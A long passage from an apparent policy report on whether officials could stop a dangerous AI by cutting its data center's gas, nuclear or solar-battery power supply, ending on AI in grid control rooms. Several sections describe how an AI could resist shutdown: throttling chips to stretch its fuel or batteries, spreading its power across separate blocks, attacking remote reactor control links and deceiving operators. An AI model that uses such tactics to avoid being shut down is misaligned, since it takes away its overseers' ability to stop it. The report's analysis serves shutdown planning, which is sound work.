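Trucks are therefore a poor substitute for a pipeline at full output, and companies mostly offer them for smaller or temporary jobs. VoltaGrid and similar firms can truck in compressed gas while crews build the permanent pipeline. In *Energy Solutions That Deliver Speed & Reliability*, Kinder Morgan offers data centers LNG by truck, both before a pipeline arrives and as backup. But a site that cut its load by nine tenths would need only one LNG tanker truck an hour. The remaining 100 MW could run many copies of a model, so officials who closed the valve would also have to stop the trucks.

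How much fuel a site stores depends on the owner. Holbrook and colleagues list independent pipeline feeds, stored LNG and dual-fuel engines as ways to survive a supply failure. Enchanted Rock's *Building Data Center Resiliency with Strategic Site Selection* recommends propane tanks for sites that can get only interruptible gas. A 1 GW plant would need 4.8 million gallons of LNG to match the two days of diesel that some grid-supplied sites keep.

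That much storage is possible. A large utility LNG tank can hold around a billion cubic feet of gas, or five days' supply for this plant. But the tank would be visible in satellite images, and filling it would require LNG deliveries or on-site liquefaction equipment.

Dual-fuel machines can burn either gas or a liquid such as diesel. At the rate used earlier for backup generators, generating a gigawatt would take about 1.7 million gallons of diesel a day. That is a smaller volume than the LNG needed for the same output, and diesel is easier to store because it needs no cooling. NERC reported in 2017 that many new power plants were leaving out dual-fuel equipment to save money. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) notes that some Texas plants now have extra fuel on site in case gas runs short.

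### When the fuel stopped

During the Texas storm of February 2021, the state's gas production fell to 70 percent below its January average. FERC and NERC attribute 58 percent of the decline across the affected region to the weather, including frozen equipment and roads that crews couldn't use. They attribute another 23.5 percent to lost electricity. Some of that electricity was lost because ERCOT ordered blackouts to save the grid, and utilities cut power to gas facilities that nobody had listed as critical. This left less fuel for power plants.

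Fuel problems affected 357 gas-fired generating units in Texas and neighboring states, most of them before the ordered blackouts began. Only 29 percent of these units had firm contracts for both the gas and its transportation, while many pipeline companies said they had met all their firm commitments.

An off-grid AI site in Texas therefore depends on the grid indirectly, through the wells and processing plants that supply its gas. But blacking out a region to cut the site's gas supply would be a terrible way to stop an AI. The supply would fall gradually and unevenly, and people would lose heat and light long before the site's last engine stopped.

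Firm contracts gave less protection in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. ScottMadden's *Winter System Performance* reports that failures of firm supply or transportation caused the loss of 16.5 GW of generation, compared with 14 GW from interruptions to interruptible service. Concentric Energy Advisors' *National reliability officials recommend study of additional natural gas infrastructure* reports that pipelines also lost electricity. Eight of the 15 that investigators asked had a combined 53 power losses at their facilities, totaling almost 467 hours.

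New York City nearly lost its whole gas system when pipeline pressure dropped, but stored liquefied natural gas kept it running. Restoring service could have taken months, which is a strong reason not to shut off gas upstream of a city, even briefly. A utility can restore electricity to a neighborhood by closing a breaker, but restoring gas is slow and labor-intensive.

The system did better in early 2026, when Winter Storms Fern and Gianna struck. On Fern's worst day, January 26, the US lost 18.3 billion cubic feet of daily production, almost 17 percent of its supply, according to Myers's *Winter Storm Fern shuts in 18.3 bcfd of US gas production*. That much gas would fuel about 90 one-gigawatt plants. Demand was also at a record, averaging 165.6 billion cubic feet a day over seven days, according to the American Gas Association's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

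Yet gas-fired plants had fewer outages during Winter Storm Fern than the market expected, according to Wood Mackenzie. FERC says pipelines and suppliers declared only a few short emergencies that excused them from deliveries. NERC's president, Jim Robb, was less comfortable, saying that several problems had "brought the system close to the edge." A data center with firm contracts would probably have kept its gas through Fern, but that judgment covers only one storm. Freeze protection for gas equipment is still voluntary in most of North America, according to Power Magazine.

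### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

The Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's business computers. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's account to Congress, the control center's operations supervisor ordered a halt in case the attack spread to the computers that run the pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m., less than an hour after the employee found the note, and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10.

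The supervisor did not need to wait for the chief executive, because Colonial authorizes every employee to stop work if they think its systems are unsafe. A pipeline company with a similar rule could respond very quickly to an AI that was attacking the company's controls. It is much less clear that an employee could use the rule against a paying customer whose AI was dangerous in some other way.

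Keeping the pipeline shut was harder, because it supplied nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast and drivers began panic-buying. Colonial paid the ransom to speed up the restart and began returning the whole system to service on May 12. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that workers had run some segments by hand in the meantime, but that many of the older employees who knew how were retiring. Colonial shut everything because it didn't know how far the attack had spread. Closing only the branch line to one data center would put far less pressure on officials to reopen it.

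### Can officials cut off just one site?

A site that generates its own power from gas still depends on an outside supplier, but for gas instead of electricity. If the gas arrives through a single branch line that serves only that site, the gas supplier may be better able to shut the site down than an electric utility would be. Closing the valve stops the site's main generators within about an hour without cutting off the neighbors' gas, and if the site is off-grid, the shutdown doesn't disturb the grid. The line also runs for miles outside the owner's fence, so police or soldiers could reach a valve without storming the compound.

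Texas developers are building lines like this. Crusoe applied in its own name for a 16-inch line to a power plant at Abilene, and the developer of a site at Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. If the Sweetwater line were also 16 inches wide, it would hold about an hour and a half of fuel for a 1 GW plant. A developer that owns its branch can refuse to close the valves on it, but the company that owns the main pipeline can normally stop gas from entering the branch.

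A branch line can also delay a site before it opens. Project Jupiter, the OpenAI campus in New Mexico, was due to get gas from the new Green Chile pipeline on August 15, 2026, but the pipeline's route still hadn't been approved by then. The pipeline company proposed February 2027 instead, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May. That project needs federal approval. In Texas, a developer building within the state deals mainly with the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The developer of a private line there can't force landowners to sell access, though, so one refusal means rerouting the line.

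Cutting off the gas is a worse option than opening the utility's breaker where a site has two independent pipelines, several days of LNG or a shared line that also heats a town, because officials would have to coordinate more companies, wait longer or harm more people. It would also have little effect on some data centers that draw power from the grid. For example, a new pipeline in Louisiana will carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day to power plants that Entergy is building to serve Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. Closing the pipeline would stop those plants, but Hyperion could still draw on the grid's other power sources, so opening the utility's breaker would be the better first step.

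## Does a nuclear plant next door remove the check?

Blocking fuel deliveries is a slow way to stop a nuclear plant, because the fuel is already inside the reactor. A large reactor runs for 18 to 24 months before operators shut it down to replace part of the fuel, often about a third. A 1 GW reactor uses roughly 25 tons of fuel a year, which a few trucks can carry. A gas plant of the same size would need 240 tanker loads of LNG a day.

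If officials stopped fuel deliveries at a random moment, the next refueling would be 9 to 12 months away on average. The plant might already have the new fuel in storage, and even without it, operators could run the reactor for some weeks past that date at gradually falling power. A fuel embargo would therefore be useless in an emergency. But a nuclear plant depends more on people and outside services than a gas plant does.

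### What the plant needs every day

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adopted a rule in 1983 that sets a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. In its staffing guidance, the NRC traces the rule to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators, who supervise, and two other operators. Filling these four posts around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 17 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting time for training, vacation or sick leave.

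The NRC enforces these rules closely. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a violation at the H. B. Robinson plant, where every operator left the area around the controls for 5 to 10 seconds while the reactor was at full power. A colleague without an operator's license noticed and told the last operator who had left to go back.

A company would struggle to replace its operators quickly, because each license covers only particular reactors. The rules in eCFR's *Licenses* (2026) also require operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep a license active.

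Operators are a small part of a nuclear plant's workforce. A typical US plant employs 500 to 800 people, including mechanics, electricians, chemists and radiation specialists, and hires hundreds of contractors for each refueling. Federal security rules (eCFR) also require armed guards and regular tests of their performance, so a nuclear plant is probably the hardest kind of power plant to enter by force. Officials would do much better with its staff on their side.

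The plant also needs water. A nuclear plant with cooling towers evaporates about 670 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 1 GW plant loses around 16 million gallons a day.

Most large reactors need the grid even though they generate electricity. The pumps and controls that keep the fuel cool normally have an outside power supply, with diesel generators in reserve. Under typical license conditions, a plant that loses all its outside lines must restore one within 24 hours or start shutting down. A data center next to a large reactor is therefore unlikely to be off-grid the way some gas-powered sites are.

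### How people shut down a reactor

An operator in the control room can stop the reactor with a switch or button. Control rods then move into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. This takes a few seconds, and the plant stops generating electricity almost immediately. Automatic systems do the same if temperature, pressure or another reading passes a set limit.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so staff have to keep cooling it. A reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity produces about 3 GW of heat. An hour after shutdown, its fuel still gives off around 1.5 percent of that, or 45 MW, and after a day it gives off more than 10 MW. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled their backup power and three cores melted. Destroying a nuclear plant's grid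 connection to stop an AI would risk a similar accident.

The NRC can order a company to shut down a reactor, and the order can take effect immediately, but the agency has no switch to shut one down remotely. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The NRC's legal powers may also fit an AI emergency better than the Department of Energy's power to manage electricity shortages. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC issue orders to protect life and property or to promote "the common defense and security". A company could still argue in court that the law is about the dangers of nuclear material and that nothing was wrong with its reactor.

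In many cases, people could open the breaker on the line to the data center without shutting down the reactor. The computers would then have only their backup power, while the reactor kept supplying the grid.

### The deals with technology companies

Amazon's campus next to the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known attempt to connect a data center directly to a reactor. The plant's owner, Talen, wanted to raise the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. Federal regulators rejected the change in November 2024, as JD Supra's *FERC's New Order on Data Center Co-Location* recounts. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon agreed on up to 1,920 MW through the grid instead, and scheduled the switch to grid supply for spring 2026.

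Under the new arrangement, the local utility delivers the electricity, so it has a breaker that can cut off the campus while the reactors keep running. But shutting down the reactors would no longer black out the campus, because the grid could supply it from elsewhere.

Most of the other large deals also rely on the grid.

| Buyer and supplier | Capacity | Route to the buyer | Status in late 2026 |
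|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | The grid, under the 2025 deal | Reactors operating; supply due to grow in stages until 2032 |
| Microsoft, Crane | 835 MW | The grid | Restart due in 2027 |
| Google, upgrades at 11 Constellation reactors | 890 MW | The grid | Reactors operating; extra output still to come |
| Google, Kairos Power's small reactors | 500 MW | The grid | First power due in 2030 |
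| Amazon, X-energy's small reactors in Washington State | 320 MW at first | The grid | Due in the early 2030s |
| Meta, small reactors from Oklo and TerraPower | Up to about 4,000 MW | The grid for Oklo's Ohio site | First power due in 2030 from Oklo and 2032 from TerraPower |

Only Amazon's deal at Susquehanna uses electricity that reactors already produce. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) describes a 20-year purchase agreement that Google signed in October. The uprates add an average of about 81 MW of output per reactor at plants that already have operators, guards and grid connections.

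Headlines can make the restarts sound further along than they are. The Tom's Hardware article *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the reactors' total capacity at 2.25 GW. The largest of the three is Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. The 1979 accident happened at the reactor next to it.

Crane was still closed in September 2026. Its owner, Constellation, had asked the NRC for an exemption and three license changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The company said the project was ahead of schedule and had involved hundreds of employees and contractors.

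Even a finished reactor needs permission to use the grid. Federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to the Crane reactor from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Microsoft will buy Crane's output, but its data centers won't have a private line to the reactor, so officials who wanted to cut power to the data centers would still go to the local utilities.

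### The federal order on data centers beside power plants

The dispute over Susquehanna led FERC to review the rules for such sites throughout PJM's region, which includes the plant. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* reports that by November 2024, data centers and other large customers that wanted to share a site with a power plant had already requested studies for nearly 8.5 GW.

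On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's terms for these arrangements were inadequate. It ordered PJM to create three transmission services, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025) explains. One is the temporary, interruptible service for customers waiting for grid upgrades. The other two let a customer pay for a limited amount of grid power, either guaranteed or interruptible, and get the rest from the plant next door. FERC said the new rules would protect reliability and consumers in a region of more than 67 million people.

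A limit on grid power could make shutting down the reactor more effective. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center takes 800 MW from a reactor and has a contract for only 200 MW from the grid. If the reactor stopped, the data center would have to cut its use by four fifths or turn on its backup generators. To cut off the remaining 200 MW, officials would also have to open the grid breaker, as they would at a grid-parallel gas site.

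PJM had to file detailed terms by February 16, 2026, and the parties could submit arguments until April 17, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. FERC's June orders to the six grid operators also covered data centers next to power plants. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders put the operators on a "short leash" but stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

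In November, PJM proposed a joint one-year review that could help a developer who wants to build a data center and a reactor at the same time. The reactor would still need an NRC license and take years to build.

### Reactors that run for years with few people

Small reactors could weaken the check more than large ones, because some are designed to run for many years without new fuel or a full control room. Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor, for example, should produce 5 MW for at least eight years on one load of fuel.

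In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. The rules give more freedom to plants that could handle every accident in their safety analysis without human help. To qualify, a plant must rely on safety features that a plausible human mistake could not disable, according to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026).

Operators at these plants don't need individual licenses from the NRC. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives a general license to anyone whose job may include handling the controls, and the company trains and tests them under a program the NRC has approved. That would make it easier for a company to replace an operator who refused to restart a reactor.

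Part 53 requires the company to have enough human operators to monitor the reactor continually, and they must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location" (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, 2026). That wording seems to allow a control room far from the reactor. If so, an emergency shutdown could depend on a communications link that an AI might attack.

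eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows a reactor's output to follow changes in demand if an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse an unsafe request. A data center's software could therefore request more power and the reactor's software could grant it, while a person only monitors the plant.

Part 53 also lets a manufacturer fuel a reactor at a factory and then ship it to its site, and it makes it easier to build reactors closer to towns, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

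The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would go further for microreactors, allowing remote or fully autonomous operation and replacing full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. One construction permit could cover many sites or a large area. According to Power Magazine, a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. An operator who distrusted an AI might be able to stop many reactors from one place, but if the AI deceived that operator, fewer other people would be in a position to stop it.

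Part 57, which comes from a 2025 executive order to speed up licensing, was still only a proposal in late October 2026. gHale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major rule the NRC finalized under that order was a different one, on reusing test data from government reactor programs.

Long-lived reactors already exist. The US Navy's Virginia-class submarines can run for about 33 years without refueling, but each carries a crew of more than 130 who operate and repair the reactor and everything else on board. Russia has operated two 35 MW reactors on a barge in the Arctic since 2020, also with a crew.

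Engineers have much less experience with reactors that run unattended. In 1965 the United States launched SNAP-10A, a small reactor that produced about 500 watts in orbit, less than one of today's leading AI chips uses. It ran for 43 days until an electrical fault elsewhere in the spacecraft shut it down. No commercial microreactor has yet run for years without anyone on site.

A reactor would not have to be large to keep an AI running. The New Carlisle data center would need about 250 of the 5 MW eVinci reactors to replace its 1,244 MW. But just one could power around 30 of Microsoft's newest racks, including cooling, and each rack has enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters.

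Governments could most easily block such a project before the reactor started. The NRC must license it, and many designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which few companies make. In September 2026 the microreactor developer Antares signed a multi-year contract for this fuel with Centrus, according to World Nuclear News. Once the fuel was loaded, refusing to supply more would have no effect for years, and officials would need the operators' cooperation or physical access to the site to shut the reactor down.

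## Could AI run on solar panels and batteries alone?

An AI is hardest to stop through its power supply when its site runs only on solar panels and batteries. Such a site has no utility breaker or gas valve, needs no fuel deliveries, and, unlike a nuclear reactor, doesn't require licensed operators. No supplier can cut off its electricity, so if the owner refuses to cooperate, people would have to go to the site to shut off the power.

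### How big would the site be?

Take a data center that draws a constant 100 MW. In a day it uses

100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 MWh.

Solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sun. Over a year, counting nights and clouds, panels in a sunny place average about 25 percent of it, so the site needs

100 MW ÷ 0.25 = 400 MW of panels.

If the panels produce useful power for eight hours a day, batteries have to cover the rest:

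100 MW × 16 hours = 1,600 MWh.

These figures are minimums. Lithium batteries return about 90 percent of the energy put into them, and that loss alone raises the panel capacity needed to about 430 MW.

Bad weather adds much more. Suppose three overcast days in a row cut the panels to a third of their average output. The original 400 MW of panels would produce 800 MWh a day, 1,600 MWh less than the site needs. To keep every computer running, the owner would need another 4,800 MWh of batteries or three times as many panels. Most of that equipment would sit idle for the rest of the year, so the last few percent of reliability would cost far more than the first 90 percent.

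Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues simulated off-grid sites hour by hour across the continental United States in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*. One of their designs, in eastern Colorado, would power 45,000 GPUs 99 percent of the time with 399 MW of solar panels and about 1,190 MWh of batteries. They rate the site at 57 MW, which is a peak with a safety margin, but their figures for each server imply an average draw of 41 to 47 MW. The table scales the design up to a constant load of 100 MW.

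| For a constant 100 MW | Simple calculation | Colorado design, 99 percent uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 400 MW | 850 to 970 MW |
| Batteries | 1,600 MWh | 2,500 to 2,900 MWh |
| Land for panels | 1,700 acres, or 2.6 square miles | 3,600 to 4,100 acres, or about 6 square miles |
| Cost of the power system | $0.8 billion | $1.5 to $1.7 billion |

The land and cost figures use Newkirk and colleagues' assumptions, and costs are in 2022 dollars. The researchers label their battery price as per kilowatt-hour, but that price gives their total only if it is per kilowatt of a four-hour battery, so the table uses that unit.

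Even the larger system could be without power for 88 hours a year. Newkirk and colleagues' cost estimates range from 15 cents per kWh in the sunniest regions to $1.10 on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, and the worst cloudy spells affect the cost more than latitude does.

Other kinds of storage could cover longer gaps. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing summer energy for winter as hydrogen in underground salt caverns, and estimates that this would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. The data center developer Crusoe has ordered 12,000 MWh of iron-air batteries, according to ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator*. That much storage would run a 100 MW site for five days.

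An AI that only wanted to keep running could manage with much less. If it switched off nine tenths of the chips, 1,600 MWh of batteries would last almost a week with no sun. On the overcast days in the example, the panels could support about 33 MW. A company that sells inference around the clock cares about near-perfect reliability, but an AI could do without it and wait out bad weather.

### What have developers designed and built?

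The best-known study, published in December 2024, came from staff at the payment company Stripe, the software company Paces and Scale Microgrids, which develops small power systems that can run without the wider grid. According to Heatmap, the study estimated that a data center with 90 percent of its energy from solar and the rest from gas would pay about $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $93 for a system with 44 percent solar and $86 for large off-grid gas turbines alone.

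These designs are hybrids, with enough gas generation to supply 125 percent of the site's demand. If the gas were cut off, the 90 percent solar design would still have most of its energy. Zeke Hausfather, who co-wrote the study, told Heatmap that costs rise exponentially as the solar share approaches 100 percent. The study did include a case in which the data center runs only 90 percent of the time, which Hausfather thought was "probably a little too heretical for anyone today".

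Later work mostly supports the idea that such sites are practical. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) also recommends 90 percent solar and 10 percent gas, and shows a 500 MW site with 19.7 square miles of panels. It cites an estimate that the southwestern United States has enough land for more than 1,200 GW of these systems.

Researchers disagree about whether solar panels and batteries make financial sense for AI. Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, compared nine ways to generate power on site and found that none was cheaper than a grid connection. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, however, puts a price on the time GPUs spend waiting for power and, on that basis, finds that solar and batteries are the cheapest option in 70 to 89 percent of locations in the continental US.

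For a leading AI company, construction time probably matters more than cost. Based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of inference revenue, 100 MW of computing could earn $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the larger system in the table in about two months. Building it takes roughly two years in Newkirk and colleagues' model. The Stripe study describes 12 to 18 months as possible, but *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a mid-2025 article by the same team in North American Clean Energy, acknowledged that nobody had yet built such a system at large scale.

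The main working example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened in June 2025. It runs on solar panels and secondhand electric car batteries, and Redwood Materials says construction took just under four months. Crusoe (2025) presented the data center as off-grid, but it has a grid connection. Crusoe (2026) reports that the microgrid was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, so it was unavailable for about 41 hours, and that grid backup raised the availability of Crusoe's cloud service to 99.9 percent.

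The companies give the system's capacity as 12 MW and 63 MWh. Holbrook and colleagues interpret the 12 MW as solar capacity. That seems high, because Latitude Media describes 20 acres of panels, and that area would hold only about 5 MW at the spacing Newkirk and colleagues assume. Either way, the system was large for its load. Latitude Media calls the first data center a 1 MW proof of concept, and judging by Crusoe's later figures, it drew about 3 MW at most. The batteries could have supplied that load for 21 hours or more.

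Crusoe plans to expand the data center to 20 MW on the same power system. At that load the batteries would last about three hours, and even 12 MW of panels would supply only 3 MW on average. Unless the companies add panels, most of the electricity will have to come from the grid. The Nevada site shows that solar and batteries can run AI chips for months with few interruptions, but only at a few megawatts and with the grid as backup.

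### Why short circuits are a problem

Panels and batteries produce direct current (DC), while most data centers distribute alternating current (AC), so the site needs inverters to convert DC to AC. During a short circuit, inverters may supply too little current to trip an ordinary breaker, as at a site with only batteries and fuel cells. The fault could then keep heating the cables, or the inverters could shut down automatically and black out the site.

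Holbrook and colleagues say that an off-grid solar site has to buy two kinds of equipment to deal with this. Grid-forming inverters set the voltage and frequency instead of following a grid. Synchronous condensers are heavy machines that spin like a generator without burning fuel, and they can deliver the surge of current that a breaker needs to trip. This equipment can solve the problem, but the condensers add bearings and lubrication systems that someone has to maintain.

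Another option is to distribute DC throughout the site and leave out the inverters. Newkirk and colleagues find that this cuts costs by 17 percent on average, but they don't model the equipment for handling faults. Direct current is harder for a breaker to interrupt because it never falls to zero, as alternating current does 120 times a second.

### How long would it run with nobody there?

The panels would probably outlast everything else. Newkirk and colleagues assume that they lose 1 percent of their output in the first year and 0.55 percent a year after that, so they would still produce about 94 percent after a decade. Dust would reduce output sooner. If it reduced output by 0.1 percent each day, the panels would lose almost 10 percent in 100 dry days, though heavy rain would wash much of the dust off. Newkirk and colleagues also assume that the panels turn to follow the sun. A broken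 motor would leave a row stuck at one angle, where it would still produce power, but less of it.

The batteries also age slowly, because an off-grid site needs so many that each one is used lightly. In Newkirk and colleagues' simulations, the batteries are fully charged more than a quarter of the time and lose only 11 percent of their capacity in 13 years. They must be kept cool to last this long, since they age about twice as fast with every 10°C rise in temperature. If the cooling failed in a desert summer, safety controls might disconnect the batteries long before they wore out.

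Inverters are less durable. A site with 400 MW of panels and 400 MW of batteries would have 1,600 of them if it used the 500 kW units that Newkirk and colleagues assume for AC designs. As an illustration, if each inverter failed once every ten years on average and nobody repaired it, the site would lose about 150 in the first year and almost 40 percent within five years. The AI could respond by switching off chips to match the remaining power.

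Some failures would be more sudden. The chips need pumps, fans and clean coolant, and would overheat within minutes if cooling stopped. Some cooling systems also evaporate water, so people could still cut off the water supply unless the site used dry coolers. A fault in the main switchgear could cut power to the whole site at once, and the power might stay off until someone came to reset a breaker.

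Nobody has run a large solar-powered data center untended, so any estimate of how long it would last is a guess. Crusoe's seven months don't answer the question, because the site is on Redwood's own campus, where staff could presumably fix things. A site with spare pumps and far more panels than it needed might keep some of its chips running for years. A commercial site that its staff suddenly abandoned could fail within weeks because of one leak or tripped breaker. Solar power removes the need for fuel and lengthens the time between repairs, which makes an AI less dependent on human upkeep, but mainly if the AI has prepared.

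### What could people still do?

Officials would have fewer chances to stop a solar and battery site before it opened. The site burns no fuel, so it avoids the air permits that have delayed gas plants, and it needs no pipeline. North American Clean Energy notes that 95 percent of West Texas is privately owned, which reduces the number of public agencies a developer has to deal with.

The equipment is a better point of control. An expert told Newkirk and colleagues that existing suppliers take about 12 months to fill a large order of a key battery material, but building a new supply chain, for example after export restrictions, would take 18 to 36 months. A government that blocked battery exports could therefore delay a project for a long time. But the project could get around the ban by using old batteries. Redwood takes in about 20,000 MWh of old batteries a year, and a 100 MW site would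 need 1,600 MWh, or 8 percent of that.

Once running, the site would be easy to find, because several square miles of panels around a data center can't be hidden indoors and show up clearly in satellite images. Police or soldiers could shut off the computers by opening the breakers that feed their buildings. A team working upstream of the buildings would have to disconnect both the panels and the batteries, since the batteries alone could run the site at full load for 16 hours and the panels alone would let the computers restart each morning.

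A site with one central power system, like those Newkirk and colleagues modeled, would have relatively few important breakers. They note that developers could also spread out the generation and storage. An AI or owner that expected a cutoff might prefer many separate blocks, each with its own panels, batteries and computers. That would slow down a team trying to shut off the power on foot, but the fields of glass panels would still be very hard to defend.

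Shutting down a solar and battery site by force would also do less collateral damage than at most other power sources. As with an off-grid gas plant, a shutdown wouldn't disturb the public grid, and there is no reactor to keep cool. The main danger would be a battery fire, which is another reason to open breakers instead of destroying equipment.

All of this assumes a large site. One of Microsoft's newest racks, with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, would draw about 170 kW including cooling. At the ratios in the table, its panels would cover three to seven acres. Latitude Media describes Crusoe's modular data centers as about the size of a shipping container, with the power equipment, cooling and racks inside. From above, one of these modules next to a few acres of panels could look like an ordinary small solar farm.

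## How much of the power system do AI systems already run?

Computers make most of the second-by-second decisions on a power grid, but few of them run what people now call AI. As of late 2026, the AI in grid control rooms and power plants mostly advises human staff. In data centers, AI directly controls some cooling systems and, in trials, how much power the chips use.

### How people and computers run a grid

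Grid operators plan in stages, and each stage corrects errors left by the one before.

1. The day before, software forecasts demand for each hour, along with wind and solar output.
2. An optimization program chooses which plants to start and how much each should produce, at the lowest total cost.
3. During the day, the program runs again about every five minutes and sends the plants new targets.
4. Every few seconds, a system called automatic generation control moves some plants up or down to hold the frequency near 60 hertz.

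The optimization is ordinary mathematics. Suppose a city needs 900 MW. Plant A can produce 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can produce 600 MW at $40. The cheapest way to supply the city is to take 600 MW from A and 300 MW from B, which costs $24,000 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 500 MW, B has to produce 400 MW and the cost rises to $26,000. A real program does this for hundreds of plants and also checks that the grid would survive the sudden loss of any one plant or line.

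Automatic generation control works from a number called the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − 60).

*B* is a negative number that describes how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, in MW per 0.1 hertz. If *B* is −500 and exports are on schedule, a drop in frequency to 59.98 hertz gives an ACE of −100 MW. The area is producing 100 MW too little, so the computer signals plants to produce more.

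Human operators can overrule all of this. They can enter a different target, suspend the automatic signals or telephone a plant. Protection relays work separately from the control room. Each measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and trips a breaker if it detects a fault.

Engineers wrote the rules and equations for this kind of automation, and grid operators have relied on it for decades. Machine learning instead finds patterns in past data. Utilities have used it to forecast demand since the 1990s. A bad forecast can waste money or leave too little spare generation, but it doesn't directly operate equipment such as breakers. Language-model agents, which are much newer, can read procedures and maintenance requests, call other programs and carry out multi-step tasks, so they could in principle take over much of an operator's work.

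| Where | What AI does | Advises or acts | What people can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control rooms | Forecasts demand, sorts alarms, reviews planned outages | Advises | Everything, since operators still give the orders |
| Power plants | Predicts faults and suggests what to repair first | Mostly advises | Staff can ignore the advice or stop the plant |
| Data center cooling | Adjusts cooling equipment | Acts, within limits | Staff can return to the ordinary controls |
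| Data center power use | Slows or pauses computing jobs when the grid is short of power | Acts, in trials and pilots | Staff can turn the software off, and the utility can open its breaker |

### Grid control rooms

The clearest example of language-model agents at work is at the California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Companies have to ask the ISO before they take a power plant or line out of service for maintenance. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the ISO receives more than 500 requests a day for plants and another 200 for lines. Reviewing a day's requests takes roughly 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes each.

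Agents now analyze more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. They compare each one with past outages, check its effect on the market and flag anything unusual. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures and watch critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and gives no figure for how often the agents miss a problem. Someone reviewing 700 requests may also look less closely at the ones the agents didn't flag.

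At the same industry panel, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent data categories that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions. The laboratory's design has agents run conventional physics-based programs, including one that tests whether a recommended action would leave the grid secure. This test would catch many mistakes. It would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to pass off a dangerous action as safe, provided the AI couldn't alter the program or its input data.

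PJM uses an AI tool from Google to help review applications from new power plants. It also sees room for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training. But *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), by PJM's chief strategy officer, says "We’re not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds more ambitious AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

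Where the AI runs also matters. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US national laboratory NLR, says that grid security rules currently prohibit cloud services, so the lab's control-room model has to run on local computers. Pacific Northwest disagrees, pointing to cloud-based designs that it says comply. If control rooms came to depend on AI in distant data centers, cutting power to those data centers would also remove tools that operators needed to keep power flowing to everyone else. A local model avoids that problem, but its developer couldn't shut it down remotely.

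### Can advice be dangerous?

An AI that only gives advice can still affect what operators do by changing what they see. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an AI tool, built by the same national laboratory, as a way to help operators interpret alarms. Security teams also get too many warnings. Utility Dive gives the example of a monitoring system that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI that reduces them to 500, leaving 9,500 that nobody looks at unless they have a reason to go back.

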